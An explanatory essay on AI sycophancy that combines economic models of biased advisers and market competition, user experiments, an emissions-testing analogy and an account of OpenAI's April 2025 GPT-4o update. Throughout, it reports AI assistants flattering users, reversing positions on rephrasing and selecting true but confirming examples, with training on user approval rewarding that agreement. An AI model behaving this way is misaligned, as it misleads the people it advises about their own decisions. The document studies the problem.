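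The slant can leave everyone worse off. Users would pay more for honest reports, and when experts are rare, the adviser would also earn more if he could commit to honesty. A market can therefore supply flattery that no customer wants. Similarly, users in the preference experiments may rate agreeing answers more highly because they think those answers are more likely to be correct, rather than because they want flattery. If raters give higher scores to answers that match what they already believe, preference training could produce the same slant without anyone at the company intending it.

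Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant where people learn the truth quickly, and they cite several cases that fit. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Sports editors at the *New York Times* did not favour the New York football teams overall in their predictions from 1994 to 2000, although local fans would presumably have liked them to. Analysts' profit forecasts are more optimistic for companies with erratic earnings, where a wrong forecast is harder to blame on the analyst. These cases don't isolate the effect of feedback, because weather differs from politics in other ways too, as Gentzkow and Shapiro partly acknowledge. The football predictions are the most useful case, because fans care about the result and usually have little money at stake.

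A rival can also provide feedback. In the model, independently owned newspapers that learn the truth report it, so a newspaper that slants its story risks exposure. If one owner controls all the newspapers, they confirm each other's stories and the slant remains. An AI user can similarly take his plan to a rival company's assistant, but that assistant has no information about how the plan will turn out either. If its developer trained it on similar ratings, it may flatter him in the same way.

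### What users notice

In experiments, people often mistake agreement for fairness. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their beliefs. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study were probably right that the disagreeable chatbots were biased, since those chatbots set out to challenge their beliefs. But they were wrong to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, because these presented facts one-sidedly. The study found that the one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Users who learn to be wary of validation would therefore still be exposed to the one-sided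 facts that change their views.

Political opinions are a hard test because people often have firm views and no agreed answer to check them against. But Cheng and colleagues found something similar when people discussed personal conflicts with AI assistants. Participants often described the flattering assistants as fair and honest, according to PsyPost. Familiarity with AI did not protect them from being influenced by the flattery.

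Compliments are easier to notice than agreement, which may be why in Sun and Wang's experiment, adapting to the user's opinion reduced trust in the assistant only when it also complimented the user. Participants also felt less pressure on their freedom to hold their own view when the assistant adapted to it. An assistant that held to a balanced position could seem pushy by comparison, even though it wasn't tailoring its answers.

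In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun says people can often recognise excessive flattery but are much less able to detect subtle shifts of opinion. She and Wang propose that assistants signal when they adapt an answer to the user. That would help, but a provider that profits from unnoticed agreement has little reason to do it.

Outside the laboratory, some users check assistants for sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users spotted sycophancy from opening words such as "beautiful" or "perfect". Others tested ChatGPT with ideas they knew to be bad, and one founder reported that it approved every weak business proposal he tried. Users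 also compared its answers with those of Claude, Gemini, a search engine or an earlier version of ChatGPT. Some noticed that ChatGPT reversed its position when they rephrased a question.

Methods for detecting flattery differ in what they can reveal. Looking for superlatives catches compliments but misses agreement expressed in neutral language. Presenting a bad idea as a test works only if the user already knows it is bad. If two assistants disagree, at least one is wrong, but the user still has to work out which.

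Rephrasing is more promising because the user doesn't need to know the right answer. The clerk could open a new conversation and present the umbrella business as a friend's plan that he thinks is foolish. If the assistant now agrees, he knows that its verdict follows his opinion. An assistant that gave the same verdict both times could still overrate every business plan, so passing the test would not prove candour. Few people are likely to run this test on an answer they already like.

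Not all users who notice sycophancy object to it. Using a rough count of words, Noshin and colleagues found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in 10% of the discussions and negative ones in 9%. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions meant to reduce it. Some users skipped the compliments, some stopped asking for personal advice, and others moved to a rival. The founder switched to Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, and was pleased that it answered an offensive joke with "that's rude". That rebuke is weak evidence about how Grok would judge a business proposal. If many customers judge candour by tone, a provider can attract them by making its assistant blunter without changing the substance of its advice.

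The Reddit study cannot show how often users detect sycophancy, because the researchers searched for words such as "flattery" and "sycophantic" and so would have missed people who were flattered without noticing. The forum's users are also younger and more technical than the public. The study is more useful as a list of what alert users try.

### Accurate examples chosen to please

All of these users had some clue, such as a compliment or a contradiction. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show how an assistant can mislead a careful user without any such clue, just by choosing examples that fit the user's hypothesis. The user then takes these examples for independent evidence.

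Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 60% chance that four in five businesses like his succeed, and a 40% chance that only one in five does. The assistant then tells him about three such businesses, all real and all successful. Each story is four times as likely if the higher success rate is correct, so he multiplies his odds of 1.5 to 1 by four three times and becomes 99% sure of the higher rate.

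His calculation is correct if the assistant picked the businesses at random. If it picked them because he sounded hopeful, it would have found three successes in either case, and the stories should not have changed his mind at all. Checking the facts would not help him, because every story is true.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let $d_0$ be what a person already knows, $h$ any hypothesis, and $d_1$ an example chosen to fit whichever hypothesis the person puts forward. Averaged over the hypotheses that people with this knowledge might put forward and the examples they might then receive,

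$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

On average, then, people come no closer to the truth. Of a hundred people with the clerk's initial beliefs, about sixty would sound hopeful and hear mostly about successes, and about forty would sound doubtful and hear mostly about failures. Nearly all would become more certain with each new story, but the two groups would move in opposite directions, so their average belief would stay at 60%. If the assistant picked its examples regardless of what they said, both groups would gradually come to believe whichever possibility was true.

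The proof assumes that users don't suspect how the assistant chooses its examples. To see what real people do, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 participants a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

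| Sequences the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever the chatbot chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no instruction to please them, became slightly more confident but rarely found the rule. Five times as many found it when the sequences were random. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to validate their thinking enthusiastically but not which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, which gives no sign that enthusiasm was the main obstacle.

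Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. The difference between sequences that fitted the guess and those that contradicted it could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths describe the ordinary chatbot as statistically equivalent to the one that confirmed guesses, but they allowed success rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, a wide margin when both rates are below 9%. The large gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is much more secure. Dropouts probably don't explain it, since counting a sixth of the random group as failures would still leave a success rate of about 25%.

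In the group with random sequences, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Most of the people who finished with random sequences still hadn't found the rule, and they were far less sure of themselves than when they started. So the most informative chatbot was also the most discouraging, and perhaps the one people were most likely to abandon. A provider that judged the two versions by completed conversations could easily choose the less informative one.

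A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a decision about a job or a marriage. People have stronger beliefs about their own lives, and may question examples they would accept in a game. They may also know of counterexamples, such as a cousin whose shop failed.

### Whether users learn to discount flattery

Users might learn to discount flattery as employers discount inflated grades. An employer who knows that a college gives nearly everyone an A stops treating an A as a sign of excellence. If users read "brilliant idea" as "acceptable idea", flattery would not mislead them and providers would gain little from it.

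Some evidence suggests that users can tell flattery from good advice. Several Reddit users skip compliments automatically, and people in the *Flattering to Deceive* experiment relied less on a model that agreed with false beliefs, although they could check its answers.

An employer judging inflated grades has an easier task than a user judging an assistant's answers. The employer sees transcripts from many graduates who were graded on the same scale, and later sees how some of them work. The user sees mainly the answers to his own questions, and the assistant's inflation can change with every hint he gives about what he hopes to hear. Du and colleagues point out that human flattery often has witnesses, who may ridicule it, whereas an assistant usually flatters in private.

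Recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which praise from a computer improved people's opinion of the computer even when they knew the praise was insincere or inaccurate. The Decoder reports that Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a response came from an AI, and that this did not weaken its effect. The second finding is weaker evidence about whether people discount flattery they recognise, because knowing that an adviser is a machine is different from knowing that it flatters.

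Even users who discounted flattery perfectly would not recover the information it removes. Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers allow for slant correctly, and in the example above the adviser still fails to warn 37% of the people with bad plans. If an assistant calls every plan promising, the clerk can learn to ignore the word, but he still won't know whether his plan is good.

Users can also discount praise too much. One Reddit user had been convinced that his project would succeed, but then concluded that ChatGPT was designed to please people. He lost all motivation and gave the project up, although he had learned nothing new about it. Users who have learned to distrust praise from assistants in general will also discount it from an assistant that praises only good work, so that assistant's provider gains no advantage from its candour.

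A candid provider could try to supply the missing feedback by having its assistant save predictions and check them later. When the clerk describes his plan, the assistant could predict that he will have fewer than twenty subscribers by March, then ask him in March how many he has. A flattering rival would hesitate to copy this because its predictions would often be wrong. But the method works only for outcomes that someone can count, such as umbrella orders, so it would not help the man who wants to know whether he owes his brother an apology.

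## What economic models predict about competing advisers

Even if users could recognise candour perfectly, providers might not offer it. A provider has to decide which customers to serve, and its best choice depends on how many rivals it has, what they offer and how much each group of customers pays.

### Two styles and a few providers

Suppose 70% of users want validation and 30% want criticism. Each provider offers one style, at the same price and quality as its rivals. Providers that offer the same style split that style's users equally. If no provider offers the style a user wants, the user accepts the other one.

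If 30% of users want criticism and the rest want validation, two providers that both validate have no reason to change. Each has half the users, and one that turned critical would have only 30%. If four providers all validate, each has a quarter of the users, so one that turned critical would increase its share to 30%.

| Providers | Share of each if all validate | Share of one that turns critical | Does it gain? |
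|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | No |
| 3 | 33.3% | 30% | No |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | Yes |

If one of four providers is critical and takes 30% of the market, the other three get 23.3% each. A second critical provider would split the 30% with the first and get only 15%, so the other three keep validating. A second provider gains by becoming critical only if there are at least six providers.

If a share $s$ of users want criticism and all $n$ providers validate, one of them gains by turning critical when

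$$s > \frac{1}{n}$$

A small minority is therefore served only when there are many providers. If only 10% of users wanted criticism, no provider would cater to them until there were at least eleven providers. In the choice experiment described earlier, 45% of people picked one of the two less agreeable assistants. If all of them wanted criticism, three providers would be enough, but many picked the neutral assistant and may not have wanted it.

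Now suppose that users who want criticism pay $30 a month and the others pay $10. Of every hundred users, the 30 who want criticism bring in $900 and the other 70 bring in $700. If two providers both validate, they earn $800 each, and either could earn $900 by switching to criticism. If both offer criticism, they again earn $800 each, and either would earn only $700 by switching back. Both therefore choose candour, although most of their users would prefer validation. This happens whenever users who want criticism pay more than 2.33 times as much as the others (70 divided by 30). With three providers, two offer criticism and earn $450 each, while the third validates and earns $700.

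The same tastes can therefore produce agreeable products, candid ones or a mixture. The result also depends on assumptions such as what users do when no provider offers the style they prefer. If they stop using assistants altogether, three validating providers each serve only 23.3% of potential users, and one of them already gains by turning critical.

The result also depends on the assumption that providers offering the same style share users equally. Suppose instead that one of two providers has a much better model and attracts 80% of users whenever both offer the same style. If both start out agreeable, the weaker provider can raise its share from 20% to 30% by turning critical. The stronger one then drops to 70%, but can return to 80% by turning critical as well. The weaker provider therefore keeps the users who want candour only if its rival finds copying slow or expensive.

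The example also assumes that each person either always wants criticism or never does. Suppose instead that every user wants validation in 70% of conversations and criticism in the other 30%. A user might want comfort after a quarrel but criticism of a tax return, for instance. If users each pick one assistant for everything, based on what they want most often, they all pick a validating one, and a critical provider gets no users however many rivals there are. If they keep one assistant of each kind and switch according to what they want, the critical provider gets 30% of the conversations.

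### How prices push products apart

Real assistants can be more or less critical, so providers have more than two styles to choose from. Economists study this kind of choice with location models. Imagine users spread evenly along a line from 0 (wants only validation) to 1 (wants only criticism). A user at $x$ who chooses a product at $a$ with price $p$ bears a total cost of

$$p + t(x-a)^2$$

where $t$ is how strongly users dislike a product that doesn't suit them. Because the distance is squared, a product twice as far from a user's taste bothers him four times as much.

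In a simple model, two free products earn the same advertising income from every user, and each user chooses the product closer to their preference on a scale from 0 to 1 between validation and criticism. If the products start at 0.2 and 0.8, each gets half the users. The first can move to 0.5 and take everyone up to 0.65, the midpoint between it and its rival. The rival then moves inward, and both settle at 0.5, the median user's preference. If most real users lean toward validation, the median user does too, and both products will lean the same way.

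Free products no longer all settle at 0.5 once there are three of them. Each would have a third of users there, but one that moved slightly to the side would take almost half. Four free products can settle in pairs, two at 0.25 and two at 0.75. As in the example with two styles, more providers can produce variety even when nobody pays.

Prices change the result for two products. Let $t$ be $20 and ignore running costs. Products at 0.25 and 0.75 each charge $10 and have half the users. If the more validating one moves to 0, it becomes less attractive to moderate users, and its share falls to about 46%. But the products are now less alike, so a small price cut wins fewer customers from the other provider, and both can charge more. The more validating product's price rises to $13.75, and its income per hundred users in the market rises from $500 to about $630. The other provider has the same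 reason to move away, so they end up at opposite ends of the line, each charging $20. If both had stayed at 0.5, users would have bought the cheaper one, and competition would have driven the price down to cost.

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) describes a price effect, which pushes competing products apart, and a market share effect, which pulls them together. When products are free, only the market share effect remains. Location models therefore predict that two free assistants will be similar and two paid ones more distinct. This prediction depends on how quickly users' dislike of an assistant grows with its distance from what they prefer. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that other curves that steepen with distance give similar results, but that a straight line gives no stable outcome.

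### Users who like to hear that they are right

A preference for a critical manner is different from a preference for a particular conclusion. Mullainathan and Shleifer model readers who want their newspaper to confirm what they already believe. Newspapers first decide how they will slant their reports, then set prices. Readers know roughly how much they will enjoy each newspaper and choose on that basis. Only then do the facts arrive. A reader's satisfaction is

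$$U = \bar{u} - \chi s^2 - \phi (n-b)^2 - P$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the value of having any news, $s$ is the slant, $n$ is what the newspaper reports, $b$ is what the reader believes and $P$ is the price. The strength of the reader's dislike of slant is $\chi$, and the strength of his dislike of contradiction is $\phi$. If the facts point to $d$, the report he likes best is a compromise between his belief and the facts:

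$$n = \frac{\phi b + \chi d}{\phi + \chi}$$

Suppose a payroll clerk would rate his umbrella business 8 out of 10, but the evidence supports a 2. He equally dislikes slant (a rating that departs from the evidence) and contradiction (a rating that departs from his own view), and his dislike of each grows with the square of the gap. He is then happiest with an adviser who gives the business a 5, for a total penalty of 18 (3² + 3²). An honest 2 has no slant, but its contradiction brings a penalty of 36 (6²). An adviser with no rivals gives a 5 and charges as much as the clerk will pay. Two competing advisers also give a 5, since either would lose him by giving a 2, but competition drives the price down to cost.

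In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, when readers share a belief and want it confirmed, the slant is the same with one newspaper, two or many. If readers want only accuracy, all newspapers report accurately, with or without competition. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, by contrast, slant arises because readers have difficulty judging accuracy, so an independent rival can reduce it.

The result changes when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs range from −1 to 1 and the facts point to 0. A single newspaper reports 0 to suit the average reader. Two competing newspapers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their most extreme readers, because being further apart lets them charge more. If readers dislike slant and contradiction equally, the newspapers report −0.75 and 0.75, halfway between the facts and those positions. The average reader therefore gets more slanted news than a monopoly would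 supply. This holds only if readers' beliefs are not too far apart, because otherwise the newspapers move inward to keep moderate readers.

A company that owned both newspapers would also give them different slants, but neither would be more slanted than its most extreme readers' views, because the company would have no rival and so no price war to avoid. Similarly, an AI company could offer several personality settings to serve different tastes without making any setting extreme.

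Mullainathan and Shleifer find one benefit of disagreement. The newspapers in their model slant by leaving out facts, and newspapers with opposite slants leave out different ones. A reader who buys both gets all the facts. If both lean the same way, the reader learns only as much as the less slanted one reports.

Political questions fit the case in which readers disagree, but personal advice is closer to the case in which they share a belief, because most people who ask about a plan or a quarrel start out thinking well of their own side. The man who skipped the wedding and his brother hold opposite views, but each hopes to hear that he was right.

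The less users dislike slant, the further assistants would lean toward the person asking, and how much users dislike it depends on whether they notice it. If the clerk minded slant only a quarter as much as contradiction, his favourite verdict would rise from 5 to 6.8. As his dislike of slant approaches zero, that verdict approaches his own view, 8. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports a slight preference against extra sycophancy, which suggests that users do dislike some of it, at least when it comes with obvious flattery.

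### When rivals' biases cancel out

In other models, competition between biased advisers produces good advice. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of drug companies that each offer a doctor an assistant. Every company wants the patient to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Because each drug has one maker, one company's gain in sales is a loss for the others. If all the companies take part, their competing interests in sales cancel out, and the average of their interests is exactly the doctor's interest.

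In the general model, the providers move first. Each commits to a rule for how its assistant will converse, as a company does when it releases a model. The user knows these rules, talks to the assistants and then acts. She and the providers care about the action $a$ she takes and the true state of the world $y$. The model requires that her interest $u$ be close to a weighted sum of the providers' interests $U_i$:

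$$u(a,y) \approx \sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

When a user's payoff is a weighted sum of the providers' payoffs, competition gives her nearly the result she would get from a perfectly aligned assistant. In the most general version, she evaluates every assistant and uses only the best one. If she were doing worse than she could, any provider could offer her the ideal assistant, and she would choose it. Her payoff would rise, and so would at least one provider's, because hers is a weighted sum of theirs. That provider would already have made the offer, so she can't be doing worse in equilibrium, when no provider can gain by changing its assistant.

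Flattery fits this condition poorly because providers' incentives to flatter don't cancel out. If every provider gains the same extra amount when users act on pleasing advice, every positively weighted sum of their interests includes that gain. The condition could hold again if some provider had the opposite incentive, for instance because it served employers who lose money from mistakes. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which studies a single misaligned adviser without competitors, also describes the result as a guarantee that depends on sufficiently diverse models. Several assistants trained on similar ratings would not provide that diversity.

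Many assistants also adapt to the person they are talking to. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different aims. Providers again commit first, and each user then picks one provider, converses and acts. In one version, providers can set a different rule for each user, who sees only the rules that apply to her. In the other, each provider sets one public rule for everyone.

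Personalisation helps users in this model, as a small example based on one of the proofs shows. Two users can each guess which of 100 boxes holds a prize, or decline to guess. A right guess is worth 1 to the user, and declining is worth 0.05. Both providers know the right box. Provider A earns 0.25 if the first user guesses correctly and 0.75 if the second declines. Provider B earns 0.25 if the second user guesses correctly and 0.75 if the first declines.

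With one public rule, whatever A reveals reaches both users. A would earn 0.25 for revealing the box and 0.75 for keeping quiet. B has the same reason to keep quiet, so the market can settle in an equilibrium where both users decline and receive 0.05. With personal rules, A can tell the first user alone and gain 0.25 without affecting the second. B does the same for the second user. Each user then receives 1, and each provider receives 0.25.

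The general result requires that each provider's interest split into a separate part for each user, and that each user's interest be close to a positively weighted sum of the parts that concern her. Every user then does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all these providers share. A user who arrives later with unusual aims doesn't weaken this guarantee for the others, although she can when the rules are public. Protecting users under public rules generally requires a stronger condition, for example that providers' interests are made up of users' interests and that providers can reveal everything they know.

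Collina and colleagues tested the conditions on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted combinations of several models matched each group's answers better than any single model did, and the match improved as they added models. Among the political groups, the match was consistently worst for very conservative respondents. The study measured average errors, but the theorems depend on the worst case.

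The test is also weak evidence about candour. It counts an answer as serving a user well if people in her demographic group would be likely to choose it. That is closer to agreement than to candour, although survey questions about values may have no better answer. The models weren't competing for users either, so the test concerns the starting condition, not the effects of competition.

Both models depend heavily on the user choosing the assistant that serves her best, because a provider that tailors its assistant to her then has to serve her interests. If she instead chooses the one that makes her feel best, tailoring produces flattery designed for her.

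These models also assume that providers care about what users do after getting advice, such as which drug a doctor prescribes, and have no direct interest in being chosen. This assumption fits a sponsored medical assistant better than a subscription service, whose provider mainly wants users to renew.

### Losing customers over wrong answers

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models repeat business, which is closer to how subscriptions work. Companies buy answers from AI model makers and resell them to users. Each company announces its price and which AI model it uses, then decides how much effort to spend checking each answer. Users can't see that effort, but they learn when an answer was wrong, and then they leave. New users don't know about the company's past mistakes, so its only penalty for a wrong answer is losing the user it misled.

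Suppose checking costs 10 cents per answer and reduces wrong answers from 20% to 5%. For every hundred answers, the company spends $10 and keeps 15 customers it would otherwise have lost. Checking is profitable if each of those customers is worth more than about 67 cents in future profit. If customers never return anyway, the company does no checking. Similarly, a provider that earns almost nothing from its free users would have little reason to check their answers.

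Iyidogan and Ozkes find that companies' effort rises with the share of users for whom mistakes have serious consequences, as in law and medicine. In their numerical example, companies also switch to a more reliable and more expensive model once those users make up about a quarter of the market. All users then get more reliable answers and pay more for them. The price has to include some profit to give the company a reason to keep its customers.

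Competitive discipline depends on users noticing mistakes. If they noticed only one in ten, checking would save 1.5 customers per hundred answers instead of 15, and each customer would have to be worth $6.67 to cover the cost of checking. This seriously limits the discipline on flattery, because users often mistake it for fairness.

The model also doesn't account for customers who leave because they dislike accurate criticism. The man who skipped his brother's wedding, for example, may leave as soon as an assistant suggests an apology. Candour keeps more customers than flattery only if more people leave after discovering they were flattered than after hearing unwelcome criticism.

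A simulation shows how strongly a market can reward accuracy when users get immediate feedback. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, gave ten simulated users a choice of language models for answering factual questions. After each answer, users learned whether it was correct and adjusted their preferences. Dividing the questions in proportion to accuracy scores would have given Qwen3, the most accurate model tested, 28.9% of them. It received 57.8% in the second half of a run where it was available from the start, and 36% in a run where it arrived halfway through.

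Early arrival therefore seems to matter as well as accuracy, though two runs with ten simulated users can't establish how much. The reward for accuracy comes largely from the design, because the users cared only about accuracy and always learned the truth. If Kim and colleagues had let users adjust their preferences by how pleasant an answer was, the most pleasant model would presumably have gained in the same way.

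### Garages that pass polluting cars

Human markets can show whether businesses give in to customers who want a favourable verdict. In New York State, private garages test cars for excessive emissions, and drivers choose the garage. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied, so garages can't compete by charging less. A driver usually wants to pass, and a garage that keeps him happy may also get his repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

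*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, accounting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Each additional rival raised the share of cars that passed by 0.089 percentage points. That is a small change in the overall pass rate of 93%, but Bennett and colleagues estimate that it amounts to about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should fail.

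Drivers whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and garages with more rivals were more likely to lose these customers. The effect of competition was stronger for cars whose tests were easier to manipulate and weak for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched garages. New garages that faced competition were more lenient than established ones, which suggests that leniency helped them win their first customers.

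The location of garages isn't random, and garages that are close together might teach each other how to cheat. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates were about 0.8 points lower, rather than higher, for each nearby garage. Competition doesn't explain that difference, so these garages may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. Still, the results on older cars, luxury cars and lost customers all fit the same explanation.

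Garages are most comparable to assistants where price matters little. Garages with a fixed price compete by giving customers results they like, and free assistants might do the same. Competition made garages more lenient even though leniency was illegal and the state enforced the law. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

The effect of one more rival is small compared with earlier estimates of fraud. Studies of an older kind of emissions test, in New York, California and Mexico, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The effect also shrank as rivals accumulated and was positive only up to about the sixth. Much of the leniency may therefore come simply from depending on customers who can leave, and a market with four AI providers might be almost as lenient as one with ten.

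Credit ratings offer a second case. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay, and a better rating lets them borrow more cheaply. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose as a third agency, Fitch, competed with Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The higher ratings benefited the companies that paid for them. They could also mean that the companies had become safer, but according to Bennett and colleagues, the ratings gave investors less accurate information.

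### Where assistants differ

A lenient emissions test keeps the driver's car on the road while other people breathe the fumes, so even a driver who knows that the garage cheated has no reason to leave it. Similarly, investors bear most of the risk of an inflated rating that the issuer paid for. With an AI assistant, the user is usually the main person deceived, which gives AI markets a check that the garages lacked. If the clerk discovers that flattery cost him his savings, he has good reason to leave and to warn his friends.

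Drivers can also deliberately look for a garage that is lenient on emissions tests. Few people would knowingly choose an assistant that misleads them about their finances, so a new provider can't easily win customers by advertising flattery, although it may still attract them with answers they enjoy. Advice about quarrels is more like emissions testing. A man who quarrels with his brother after skipping a wedding feels better when an assistant takes his side, but part of the harm falls on his brother, who isn't a customer.

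Unlike a printed newspaper, an assistant can also adapt to each user. In the example with two styles, two adaptive assistants could each give validation to the 70% and criticism to the 30%, and they would split both groups equally. Users who want criticism would not have to wait for a fourth provider. But candour would no longer distinguish the providers, because both would offer it on request.

If two paid assistants can each adapt to suit every user, they are effectively the same product, and the location model predicts that competition will drive their prices down to cost. A paid provider may therefore prefer to keep a distinct character, even when it could imitate its rival's.

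For users, the result depends on what the assistant adapts to. A user who asks for harsh criticism of her business plan can get it from an assistant that follows her request. If the assistant adapts to her ratings instead, it may learn to praise her plans.

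## How user approval enters model updates and public rankings

People's first reactions to an assistant's answers can affect the answers others get, even when the assistant isn't personalised. A provider can pool the reactions of millions of people, use them to train and choose its next model, and release that model to everyone. Developers also compete for approval on public rankings computed from visitors' votes.

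### From a thumbs-up to the next model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. In preference training, OpenAI scores answers by combining several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each signal matters as much as which signals are used.

Suppose a candid answer to the payroll clerk beats a flattering one by one point on the company's other signals, but loses by two points on the signal from users. If the user signal has weight $w$ and the others share the rest, the candid answer leads by

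$$(1-w)\cdot 1 - w\cdot 2 = 1 - 3w$$

The candid answer stays ahead as long as the user signal's weight, $w$, is less than a third of the total. Suppose the model starts out giving each answer half the time. Under the preference training formula given earlier, with $\beta = 3$, it ends up giving the candid answer 89% of the time if $w$ is 0.1, but only 18% of the time if $w$ is 0.5. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a company could add a useful signal, give it too much weight and reverse its model's behaviour without deciding to make it flatter people.

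User feedback includes clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is plausible when the code doesn't run or the answer misses the question. But a user can also click it because an accurate answer hurt their feelings, and the click doesn't show the reason. It also comes too early to reflect how the advice turned out.

Once a new model looks good in the company's own tests, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. It compares their clicks, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use, including how often they come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) trace this last measure to early 2023 in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT,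 had OpenAI hire an audience measurement company to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues questioned why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, how many people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the reporters that people return because ChatGPT is useful, and that must often be true, but good advice can also end a conversation. The clerk may close the app if an assistant shows him that he would lose money on every umbrella, whereas if it praises the plan, he needs help with a brand name the next day, and later with a logo and a resignation letter. The flattering version would win an A/B test that measured daily return over a few weeks, and the test would end before he ran out of money.

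Averages can also hide the users who object. Suppose half of all users return on a given day. A more flattering version raises that rate to 52% for 90% of users but lowers it to 40% for the other 10%, who strongly dislike flattery. The overall rate rises to 50.8%, so the new version wins, even though it loses a fifth of the returning users in the group that most wants candour.

If a company builds several equally capable versions of a model and releases the one that test users like best, it will tend to pick an agreeable one, even if it never trained any of them on user ratings. Users then rate conversations with that version. If later updates start from its training recipe, they may be agreeable too.

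### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 went through all of these steps. The company wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company published neither the weights nor a test of the update without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI reached a simpler diagnosis, that training had given too much weight to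 exchanges users liked.

Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI also has staff talk to each new model before release, in what it calls a "vibe check". A member of the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team found HH "off". It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

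In OpenAI's milder account, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, some testers worried more about changes in tone and style, and some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the team did name the problem, the company had more warning than its account suggests.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI had to choose between favourable metrics and the unease of a few experts. It went with the metrics, and later called that the wrong decision.

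The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. People soon complained of absurd praise. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recorded a Reddit example in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius".

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to tell the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Some observers blamed an earlier instruction to match the user's "vibe", but according to Willison, OpenAI said this phrase had not caused the problem. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

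It is unclear why people in the A/B test liked a model that the public ridiculed. Test users may have seen the flattery in private, in answers to questions they cared about, and had no reason to suspect it. After the release, people posted their conversations, saw that strangers with silly ideas received the same praise, and invented sillier ideas to see what would happen. The complaints may also have come from a vocal minority. Neither account of the episode shows that the average user disliked HH, and the only publicly known behavioural result is that users came back to it more.

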